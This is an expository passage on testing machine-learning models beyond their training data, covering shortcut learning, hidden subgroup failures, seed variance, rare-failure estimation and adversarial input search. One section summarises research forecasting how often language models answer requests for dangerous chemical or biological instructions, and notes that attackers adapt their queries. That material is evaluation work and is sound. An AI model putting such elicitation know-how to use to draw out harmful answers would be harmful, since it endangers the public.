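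The models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their thresholds shouldn't be read as limits on what language models can do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could carry out in one response, and found 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so even this 18-fold difference would add only about four disks, and counting disks makes large improvements look small. Changing the method makes a much bigger difference. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the puzzle into small steps that language models handle separately, and it solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

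## Reading the scores: averages, correlations and hidden failures

Measuring progress on the Tower of Hanoi by the number of disks can hide a large improvement, while averages and correlations can make a method look more general than it is.

### Accuracy on the line

In-distribution accuracy is easy to measure, so developers would like to know whether the model that does best on familiar data will also do best on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on the training distribution on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a different distribution on the vertical axis. For many pairs of distributions, the points lay close to a straight line.

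The line appears most clearly after rescaling both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Writing $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the new one, the pattern is

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_Q(f)\big)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big)+b$$

For example, if $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, a model that scores 97.7% in-distribution will score about 91.9% on the new data, and one that scores 84.1% will score about 75.8%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same and the loss is predictable.

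CIFAR-10.2 is a test set built by closely following the process behind CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. On satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models, even though the score was accuracy in the worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. A higher OOD score alone may only mean that the model is better overall, so a method that is supposed to improve generalisation should land above the line.

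Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of how a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres a distance $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier that doesn't depend on this direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

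$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)\Big|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

When $d$ is large, the right-hand side is close to zero, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. A shortcut violates the assumption because the classifier learned to rely on a feature that was useful in training, and that same feature then changes.

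Under some real shifts, accuracy on the new data doesn't follow a line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. On the WILDS tumour images, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit. The line explained 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

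Miller and colleagues concluded that improving in-distribution accuracy reliably improves OOD accuracy where the linear trend holds, but left open whether this is the best way to improve it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often gone further and inferred that harmful shortcuts are rare. They reason that using a shortcut should raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower it on new data, so shortcuts should produce a falling line. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found falling lines on several datasets. But a rising line wouldn't rule out shortcuts, because they may still work on the new data.

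### Tests that leave the shortcut in place

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and learned to look for the tube doctors often insert to treat them. The tube is there only after a doctor has made the diagnosis. Testing the model at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on the tube, since that hospital also uses tubes.

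Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives formulas that show when a test would reveal it. Li's setup has two equally common labels and two features. The stable feature matches the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ in every environment. The shortcut matches it with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies between environments. The table uses Li's training values, $\gamma=0.55$ and $\rho=0.80$.

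| Data | Accuracy using the stable feature | Accuracy using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $\rho=0.80$ | 77.5% | 90% |
| New data, $\rho=0.70$ | 77.5% | 85% |
| New data, $\rho=-0.30$ | 77.5% | 35% |

Li proves that a standard linear classifier, given unlimited data, follows the shortcut whenever $\rho$ in training exceeds $\gamma$. At $\rho=0.70$ the shortcut is weaker than in training, yet a model that uses it still beats one that doesn't. The test penalises the shortcut only if

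$$\rho_{\text{test}}<\gamma$$

This also explains how accuracy on the line can coexist with shortcuts. If each model in a series uses the shortcut on more inputs than the last, and the stable feature on the rest, in-distribution accuracy rises from 77.5% to 90% across the series. Accuracy on the new data with $\rho=0.70$ also rises, from 77.5% to 85%, entirely because of the shortcut. With $\rho=-0.30$, it falls from 77.5% to 35%.

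In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. According to an earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), such a shift reverses the shortcut's relation to the label or makes it sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line, so they call these benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events that break old associations, such as a pandemic.

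The argument is a convincing warning against reading too much into a rising line. But a benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good test of shortcuts, since added noise can also break the pattern. A "misspecified" benchmark can also still support a named-shift claim. If the new hospital's patients have tubes as often as the old one's, the model will score well there, but that score isn't evidence about patients who haven't been treated yet.

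Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this directly for models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. All the models were trained on the SQuAD question set. Earlier work had documented five shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much each model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by this drop and compared that ranking with the ranking by accuracy on each of five OOD datasets.

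They report agreement as Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and $-1$ if they put every pair in the opposite order. Accuracy on SQuAD gave 0.70, NewsQA 0.75, AdversarialQA 0.76 and SearchQA 0.25. NaturalQuestions gave 0.09, which means the two rankings agreed on only about 55% of pairs. A developer who chose a model by its NaturalQuestions score could end up with one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice.

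TriviaQA was the best of the five datasets at ranking models, with a $\tau$ of 0.81 in one part of the paper and 0.87 in another. But a model trained on it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, so those shortcuts seem to work well on TriviaQA too. TriviaQA may still rank models well because stronger models score higher on most datasets and also depend less on shortcuts, in which case $\tau$ partly measures general ability. The study also compared only a small number of models, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 reflects only a few pairs. The low scores of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are stronger evidence, and they show that a different origin isn't enough to make a dataset a test of shortcuts.

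### What an average can hide

Even when the new data do include cases where the shortcut fails, the average may conceal them. Suppose a new hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 with a tube and 200 without, and a developer replaces an old model with a new one:

| Patients | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with a tube | 640 right (80%) | 760 right (95%) |
| 200 without a tube | 140 right (70%) | 100 right (50%) |
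| All 1,000 | 780 right (78%) | 860 right (86%) |

The average rises by 8 points while accuracy on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, falls by 20 points. Anyone who has recorded which patients had tubes can find this drop by scoring patients with and without tubes separately, but often nobody knows which feature to record.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a program, OODSelect, that searches for such groups without being told what they have in common. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. The program gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, collected in a list $s$, and adjusts the weights to make the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy as negative as possible:

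$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of OOD examples, and the last term keeps the total weight near a chosen subset size $S$. For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower.

| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Share of examples in subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
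|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray subset contains 55,000 of 71,433 images. The last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions don't change under this measure. But the sign flips for hospital 5 and the sketches, so those two results look unreliable.

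#### Could selection alone produce this?

It could if we used the same models for both the search and the final measurement. Suppose model A is right on 90% of 1,000 cases and model B on 80%, with independent errors and no shortcut involved. On average, both are right on 720 cases, only A on 180, only B on 80 and neither on 20. If we drop the 180 cases that only A got right, 820 remain. A is right on 88% of them and B on 98%, so the worse model scores higher on 82% of the data. If we retrained both models and their errors fell on a new random set of cases, A would again be right on about 90% of the 820 and B on about 80%.

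Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models. They used 60% of them to select examples, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. Chance errors in one group of models wouldn't recur in another, so the strong negative correlations in the table must reflect errors that the models share. Random subsets nearly always kept a positive correlation. On the X-rays, they also selected examples with some families of architectures and measured the correlation on others, which weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

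Shared errors can also come from wrong labels rather than shortcuts. Better models will disagree with wrong labels more often and so appear to do worse. The paper responds that the most frequently misclassified examples mostly show a correlation near zero. This is weak evidence, because almost every model fails on the hardest examples, which leaves little variation to correlate. Stronger evidence comes from models that can classify images from a written description without training on these datasets. The better models of this kind also scored higher on the selected X-rays, with a correlation of 0.94, although wrong labels should have hurt them too. However, some of them may already have been trained on these public images.

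The split also divides only the models, so the final correlation was calculated on the same X-rays that the program had selected. The result therefore doesn't yet show that a recognisable group of future patients is at risk. The selected X-rays did differ from the full set in some recorded traits. For example, 68% had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall, but that difference is too small to help a doctor decide when to distrust the model.

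The 77% figure also doesn't mean that better models do worse on three-quarters of individual X-rays. In the example with models A and B, both were right on 720 of the 820 remaining cases, and 80 cases caused the reversal. One version of the paper's abstract says that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of pooling unlike examples. The conference version says that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. A tester who finds a weak subgroup this way should describe it in terms of the inputs, collect new cases that fit the description and check whether the weakness is still there.

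### Retraining with another seed

Two models can also have the same in-distribution score but behave differently on other data even when they differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well in-distribution. They retrained models for tasks including image recognition, medical imaging and language, and found that models that differed only in their seed scored similarly on ordinary test data but differently on *stress tests*, which probe a particular weakness or shift.

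Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks also all sorted perfectly at the training length but had learned different rules. Choosing the seed with the best in-distribution score can't solve this, because the candidates score almost the same.

Seeds aren't the only cause of such differences. On the tumour images, Miller and colleagues averaged the accuracy of each kind of model over ten training runs, and OOD accuracy still varied widely between kinds with similar in-distribution accuracy. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

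A developer who doesn't list every seed's OOD score should at least give the lowest, the highest and the standard deviation, because the average alone can mislead. Suppose five runs all score 95% in-distribution, but 91%, 90%, 88%, 85% and 62% on a stress test. The average is 83%, but four of the models score higher than that, and a user who gets the fifth has a model that scores only 62%. If the claim is about one saved set of weights, the other runs only show how much the score might change after retraining.

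Five runs can easily miss a common outcome. In one setting, 26 of Gatmiry and colleagues' 100 sorting networks learned the rule that works on longer lists. The chance that five runs contain none of this kind is

$$0.74^5\approx 22\%$$

### Test cases that come in families

Cases made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, as do scans from one hospital, so an ordinary confidence interval is too narrow.

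Suppose a tester gives the adding network 1,000 sums in 20 families of 50. One family might contain sums with a carry through ten columns, and another a very long number plus a very short one. The network gets every sum right in 16 families and every sum wrong in the other four, for a score of 80%. Treating the sums as independent gives a 95% interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%. But the other 49 sums in each family added no information, because they all had the same result as the first.

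A tester can allow for this by resampling whole families. The tester draws 20 families at random from the original 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then computes the score on the drawn families, repeats the drawing and scoring several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Here that range runs from 60% to 95%, seven times as wide as the first interval. If the network had got about 80% right within every family, resampling families would give an interval close to the first one.

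For families of equal size $m$, statisticians summarise the loss of information with the *effective sample size*

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $r$ is the correlation between two results from the same family. With $r=1$, the 1,000 sums count as 20, and even with $r=0.1$ they count as only about 170. On WEBench, the interval around 83% runs from 75% to 91%, whereas treating the 1,461 instances as independent would give one only about four points wide.

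Dependence between cases can also distort comparisons of models. Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images from the same slide or hospital contributed to the scatter in the tumour scores. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by building datasets from a small number of pictures and altered copies of them. The scatter in OOD accuracy increased much more when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set.

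As with held-out hospitals, the interval from resampling applies to new families only if the tested ones are a fair sample of them.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital with thousands of unlabelled scans may want to estimate how accurate a model will be on them before using it. One method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled data from the training distribution. If the model is right on 90% of these examples, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. It then predicts that the model's accuracy at the hospital will equal the share of the hospital's scans above that level. Other methods compare average confidence between the two datasets, alter each input slightly and check whether the answer changes, or measure how often several models agree.

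*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. Most did well on artificial corruptions, such as noise or blur added to ordinary pictures, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or backgrounds. Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, so they made the methods look more widely useful than they are.

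Noise and blur tend to make a model both less accurate and less confident, whereas a broken shortcut may leave its confidence unchanged. In Li's example, a model that uses only the shortcut is right 85% of the time on the new data with $\rho=0.70$ and 35% with $\rho=-0.30$. In both cases, the shortcut feature takes each of its two values half the time, so the model gives the same mix of answers with the same confidence. No method that uses only the model's outputs can tell the two cases apart. Adding more models doesn't help if they all use the same shortcut, because then they agree even when they are wrong.

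A method that examines only the inputs could detect that the two features match 69% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the shortcut or the stable feature had become unreliable. Twenty labelled examples would usually be enough to tell, because the model would typically get 17 right in the first case and 7 in the second.

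## Estimating how often the method fails by random sampling

A few labelled scans can show how well a model works at one hospital, but a claim about the whole target domain requires a test that can reach every part of it. The simplest such test is to draw inputs at random from the entire domain and count the failures. This is easy for addition, because an exact program supplies the right answers and the network can do millions of sums.

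### What "random" means

Random sampling is only defined once the tester specifies a distribution. For the $10^{40}$ pairs of whole numbers below $10^{20}$, the natural choice gives every pair the same probability. This is impossible for the set of all whole numbers, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. Any distribution over an infinite domain must therefore make almost all inputs extremely rare.

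A tester could, for example, give each number one digit with probability 1/2, two digits with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, then choose the digits at random. Only about two pairs in a million would include a number with more than 20 digits. A network that fails on exactly these pairs therefore has a failure rate of about 0.0002%, even though it is right on only finitely many pairs. Testing each length separately would reveal the failures beyond 20 digits.

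A developer can sample what people ask a chatbot from past use, even though nobody can write down the distribution. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the new model writes the next reply in old conversations stripped of identifying details, and an audit counts the bad replies. The developer can then state expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates users encounter afterwards. Simulating past conversations is hardest when the model uses tools, because the developer may have to reconstruct files or websites that have since changed. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will only think of making to a more capable model.

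### What a clean run shows

The calculation used earlier for held-out hospitals also works for single inputs. If $e$ is the failure rate on the chosen distribution, a method passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

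| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below, at 95% confidence | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The last column assumes that the billion uses follow the same distribution as the tests. The bound also applies only to the first clean run on a fresh sample.

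The number 3 depends on the confidence level. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three language models on school arithmetic problems whose names and numbers could vary. Where a million runs produced no failure, they report an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million rather than 3, because they use 99% confidence and a two-sided interval.

### Carries that random sums almost never contain

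The adding network shows how much a clean run can miss. In two random decimal numbers, each column holds one of 100 equally likely pairs of digits. In 45 of them the digits add up to 10 or more, which starts a carry. In ten of them they add up to exactly 9, which passes on a carry from the column to the right but doesn't start one. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least the next nine is therefore

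$$0.45\times0.1^9=4.5\times10^{-10}$$

In a 20-digit sum, such a carry can start in any of 11 columns, so it appears in about five in a billion pairs ($11\times4.5\times10^{-10}\approx5\times10^{-9}$).

If the network loses every such carry and is otherwise perfect, a million random tests have a 0.5% chance of including at least one failure. A tester would need about 600 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. The million tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below three in a million.

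The numbers people add aren't random, either. Two amounts that add up to exactly ten billion, such as 3,141,592,653 and 6,858,407,347, produce a carry in all ten columns unless both end in zero. In accounts where parts must add up to round totals, a failure that affects five random pairs in a billion could occur every day.

### Sampling each carry length separately

A tester who suspects that carries cause the failures can group the sums by the length of their longest carry and sample each group separately, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. To make a sum whose carry passes through nine further columns, the generator picks a starting column and fills it with one of the 45 digit pairs that start a carry, then fills each of the next nine columns with one of the ten pairs that add up to 9. It fills the other columns at random and discards the sum if they make a longer carry.

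Sums of 20-digit numbers fall into 21 groups: one for sums without a carry, and 20 for sums whose longest carry passes through 0 to 19 further columns. With 3,000 sums in each group, the test takes 63,000 sums. The faulty network fails on the first sum in the nine-column group. If a network makes no mistakes, its failure rate in any one group is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. For all 21 limits to hold together at 95% confidence, each group needs about 6,000 sums.

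The results still give an overall failure rate. If $w_g$ is the share of random pairs that belong to group $g$ and $r_g$ is the failure rate within it, then

$$e=\sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

For the faulty network, $r_g$ is 1 in the groups with long carries and 0 elsewhere, so the overall failure rate is five in a billion, which plain sampling couldn't measure.

Grouping requires the tester to know in advance which feature matters. The Neural GPU, mentioned at the start, failed on symmetric inputs as well as on long carries. Grouping by carry length barely helps find a network that fails when both numbers are the same, since two random 20-digit numbers match about once in $10^{20}$ pairs. A tester also can't group by every feature, because ten features with ten levels each already make ten billion groups. Within a group, the test is still a random sample, since even the group with the longest carries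 contains $4.5\times10^{20}$ pairs.

### Drawing failures more often and correcting for it

Measuring a small failure rate takes more runs than putting a limit on it. Kim and colleagues calculate that a rate of one in 100,000, measured to within a standard error of a tenth of its size, needs about ten million runs. *Importance sampling* reduces this number. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ under which failures are more common than under the distribution of interest, $D$, and then gives each failure a weight that undoes the change:

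$$\hat e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad x_i\sim Q$$

For the adding network, $Q$ could pick one of the 11 starting columns and start a ten-column carry there. Nearly every pair it produces is about 200 million times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$, so each failure is weighted by $5\times10^{-9}$. If a network got 60 out of 100 such sums wrong, the estimated failure rate under $D$ would be three in a billion. This estimate would leave out any failures on short carries, which this $Q$ never produces.

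Kim and colleagues used a program to find $Q$. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates and took the majority answer from up to 24 attempts per version. Failures clustered on single values. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. The program starts with uniform sampling and, over ten rounds, shifts probability towards the values that appear in failures. At least a tenth of the final draws still come from the original distribution, which stops any single weight from growing too large.

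For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this approach needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval. The next largest reduction was 17-fold, and in some cases there was no reduction. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish models that look the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

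But the program updates $Q$ using only failures it has already sampled, so a round without failures leaves $Q$ unchanged. Even at the largest setting, 100,000 draws in each of ten rounds, it would almost certainly never sample a ten-column carry, so it would keep drawing random sums until the last round.

### Estimating rates from the model's activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on rare events whose probabilities were known. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to get reference probabilities, and chose tokens that ranked first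 with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually find nothing.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high.

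Their main alternative does not need to find an input that produces the target. It records the model's activations just before the output and splits each into a part along one chosen direction, which favours the target, and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, making 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones. Suppose the target requires a first part and a remainder that each occur once in 10,000 activations. The sample will contain six or seven of each, but probably no activation with both. Recombining the parts produces about 40 activations with both, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million. This works only if the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true in a real network.

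The table gives the average loss, $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
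| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its loss of 1.48 was still poor. A method would get the same loss if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or nearly four times too low. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, because they didn't reduce the error from assuming independence.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero, but treating the output as random gives a usable estimate of the probability. Their experiments differ greatly from such cases and from the failures that worry developers, since each event is a single token and the input tokens are independent.

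### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Their own method, from July 2026, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If $s$ is a score that reaches 0 when the event happens, and $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$ are rising levels, with $L_0$ below every possible score, then

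$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The carry calculation has the same form. A few hundred sums are enough to show that a carry passes through the next column about one time in ten. Multiplying nine of these probabilities gives one in a billion for the whole chain, which no one has to observe.

For a language model, the score increases as the gap between the target token and the leading token shrinks. The method fits a distribution to the activations of ordinary inputs and draws many activations from it. It keeps the highest-scoring ones, copies them, and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that brings the score below the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats until the target token leads.

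On the same models and the same range of probabilities, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided this but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities, but their errors varied more from token to token. When the loss penalised over- and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than recombination on the one- and four-layer models and matched it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

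The reference values are imprecise for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also note that some of the activations their method visits may not correspond to any text, and that it produces estimates, not certified bounds.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea of rising levels to models whose activations they can't see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. They used a second language model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gave them a distribution they could calculate with. Changing that second model changed the estimated probabilities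 substantially, so they use the results to compare models on a common basis, not to estimate how often users will see such answers.

This method suits answer length because length rises gradually, so it shows whether the search is getting closer to its target. Correctness doesn't change gradually. If the adding network handles eight-column carries with full confidence but fails on nine-column ones, no score based on its outputs will rise as the inputs approach failure, so the levels can't guide the search.

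### Right once and right every time

An adding network without randomness always gives the same answer to the same sum, but a chatbot may fail on a question it has already answered correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark introduced on 24 November, measures this on questions most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on them.

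The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and succeeded at least once in four attempts in every family. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter score, which requires a right answer every time across repeated attempts and variants. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

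Some of this gap comes from errors adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score is still more useful to anyone who wants to run a task unattended.

The exam's scores probably make the models look less reliable than they are on everyday easy questions, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started from failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions in the same areas. They kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. Even if a model failed none of the 136 families, the $3/n$ rule would only put its failure rate below about 2.2% for families of this kind.

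### Forecasting failures at the scale of use

Repeated answers to one question also give more information than a single pass or fail. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is used on a very large scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such behaviour from a small test. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand queries may all produce harmless answers, even though some may have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and others one in a billion.

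Let $t_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that in the extreme tail it roughly follows

$$-\ln t_n=C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

with constants $C$ and $\alpha$ that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. For example, if $t_{100}$ is $10^{-6}$ and $t_{1000}$ is $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

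They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 queries for each. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), so some forecasts missed by much more. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

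Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A later test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 harmful queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Estimates from a random 30% of them reliably predicted the risk of the worst query in the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting real use, because the second set is only about twice as large as the first and a random split puts paraphrases of the same question in both.

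Neither study tested a change in the kind of query. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast also depends on risk rising smoothly into the tail. A thousand random 20-digit sums usually contain no carry that passes through more than four columns. If the adding network becomes slightly less sure of its answer with each extra column, the ten riskiest sums may reveal that longer carries are a problem. If it is equally sure up to eight columns and fails at nine, those ten sums will look the same as a perfect network's, and the forecast will be wrong.

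## Searching for inputs that make the method fail

Random sums almost never reveal that a network loses long carries, but a tester who chooses the inputs can find the failure with one sum, 99,999,999,999,999,999,999 + 1. A claim that a method works on arbitrary inputs needs this kind of test, because one wrong answer refutes it, however rare the input, and people who choose their own inputs needn't follow any distribution. A search can't replace sampling, though. The tester picks inputs to make the method fail, so the share that fail doesn't estimate the method's failure rate.

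### Ways to search

The easiest search tries *boundary and extreme cases*. The tester needs only a clear statement of the domain and permission to run the method. For the adding network, these cases include 0 + 0, two equal numbers, a 20-digit number plus a one-digit number, and sums with 21-digit answers. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, normally plays on a board with 19 lines a side. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, its official networks start to behave nonsensically on boards with sides in the 30s.

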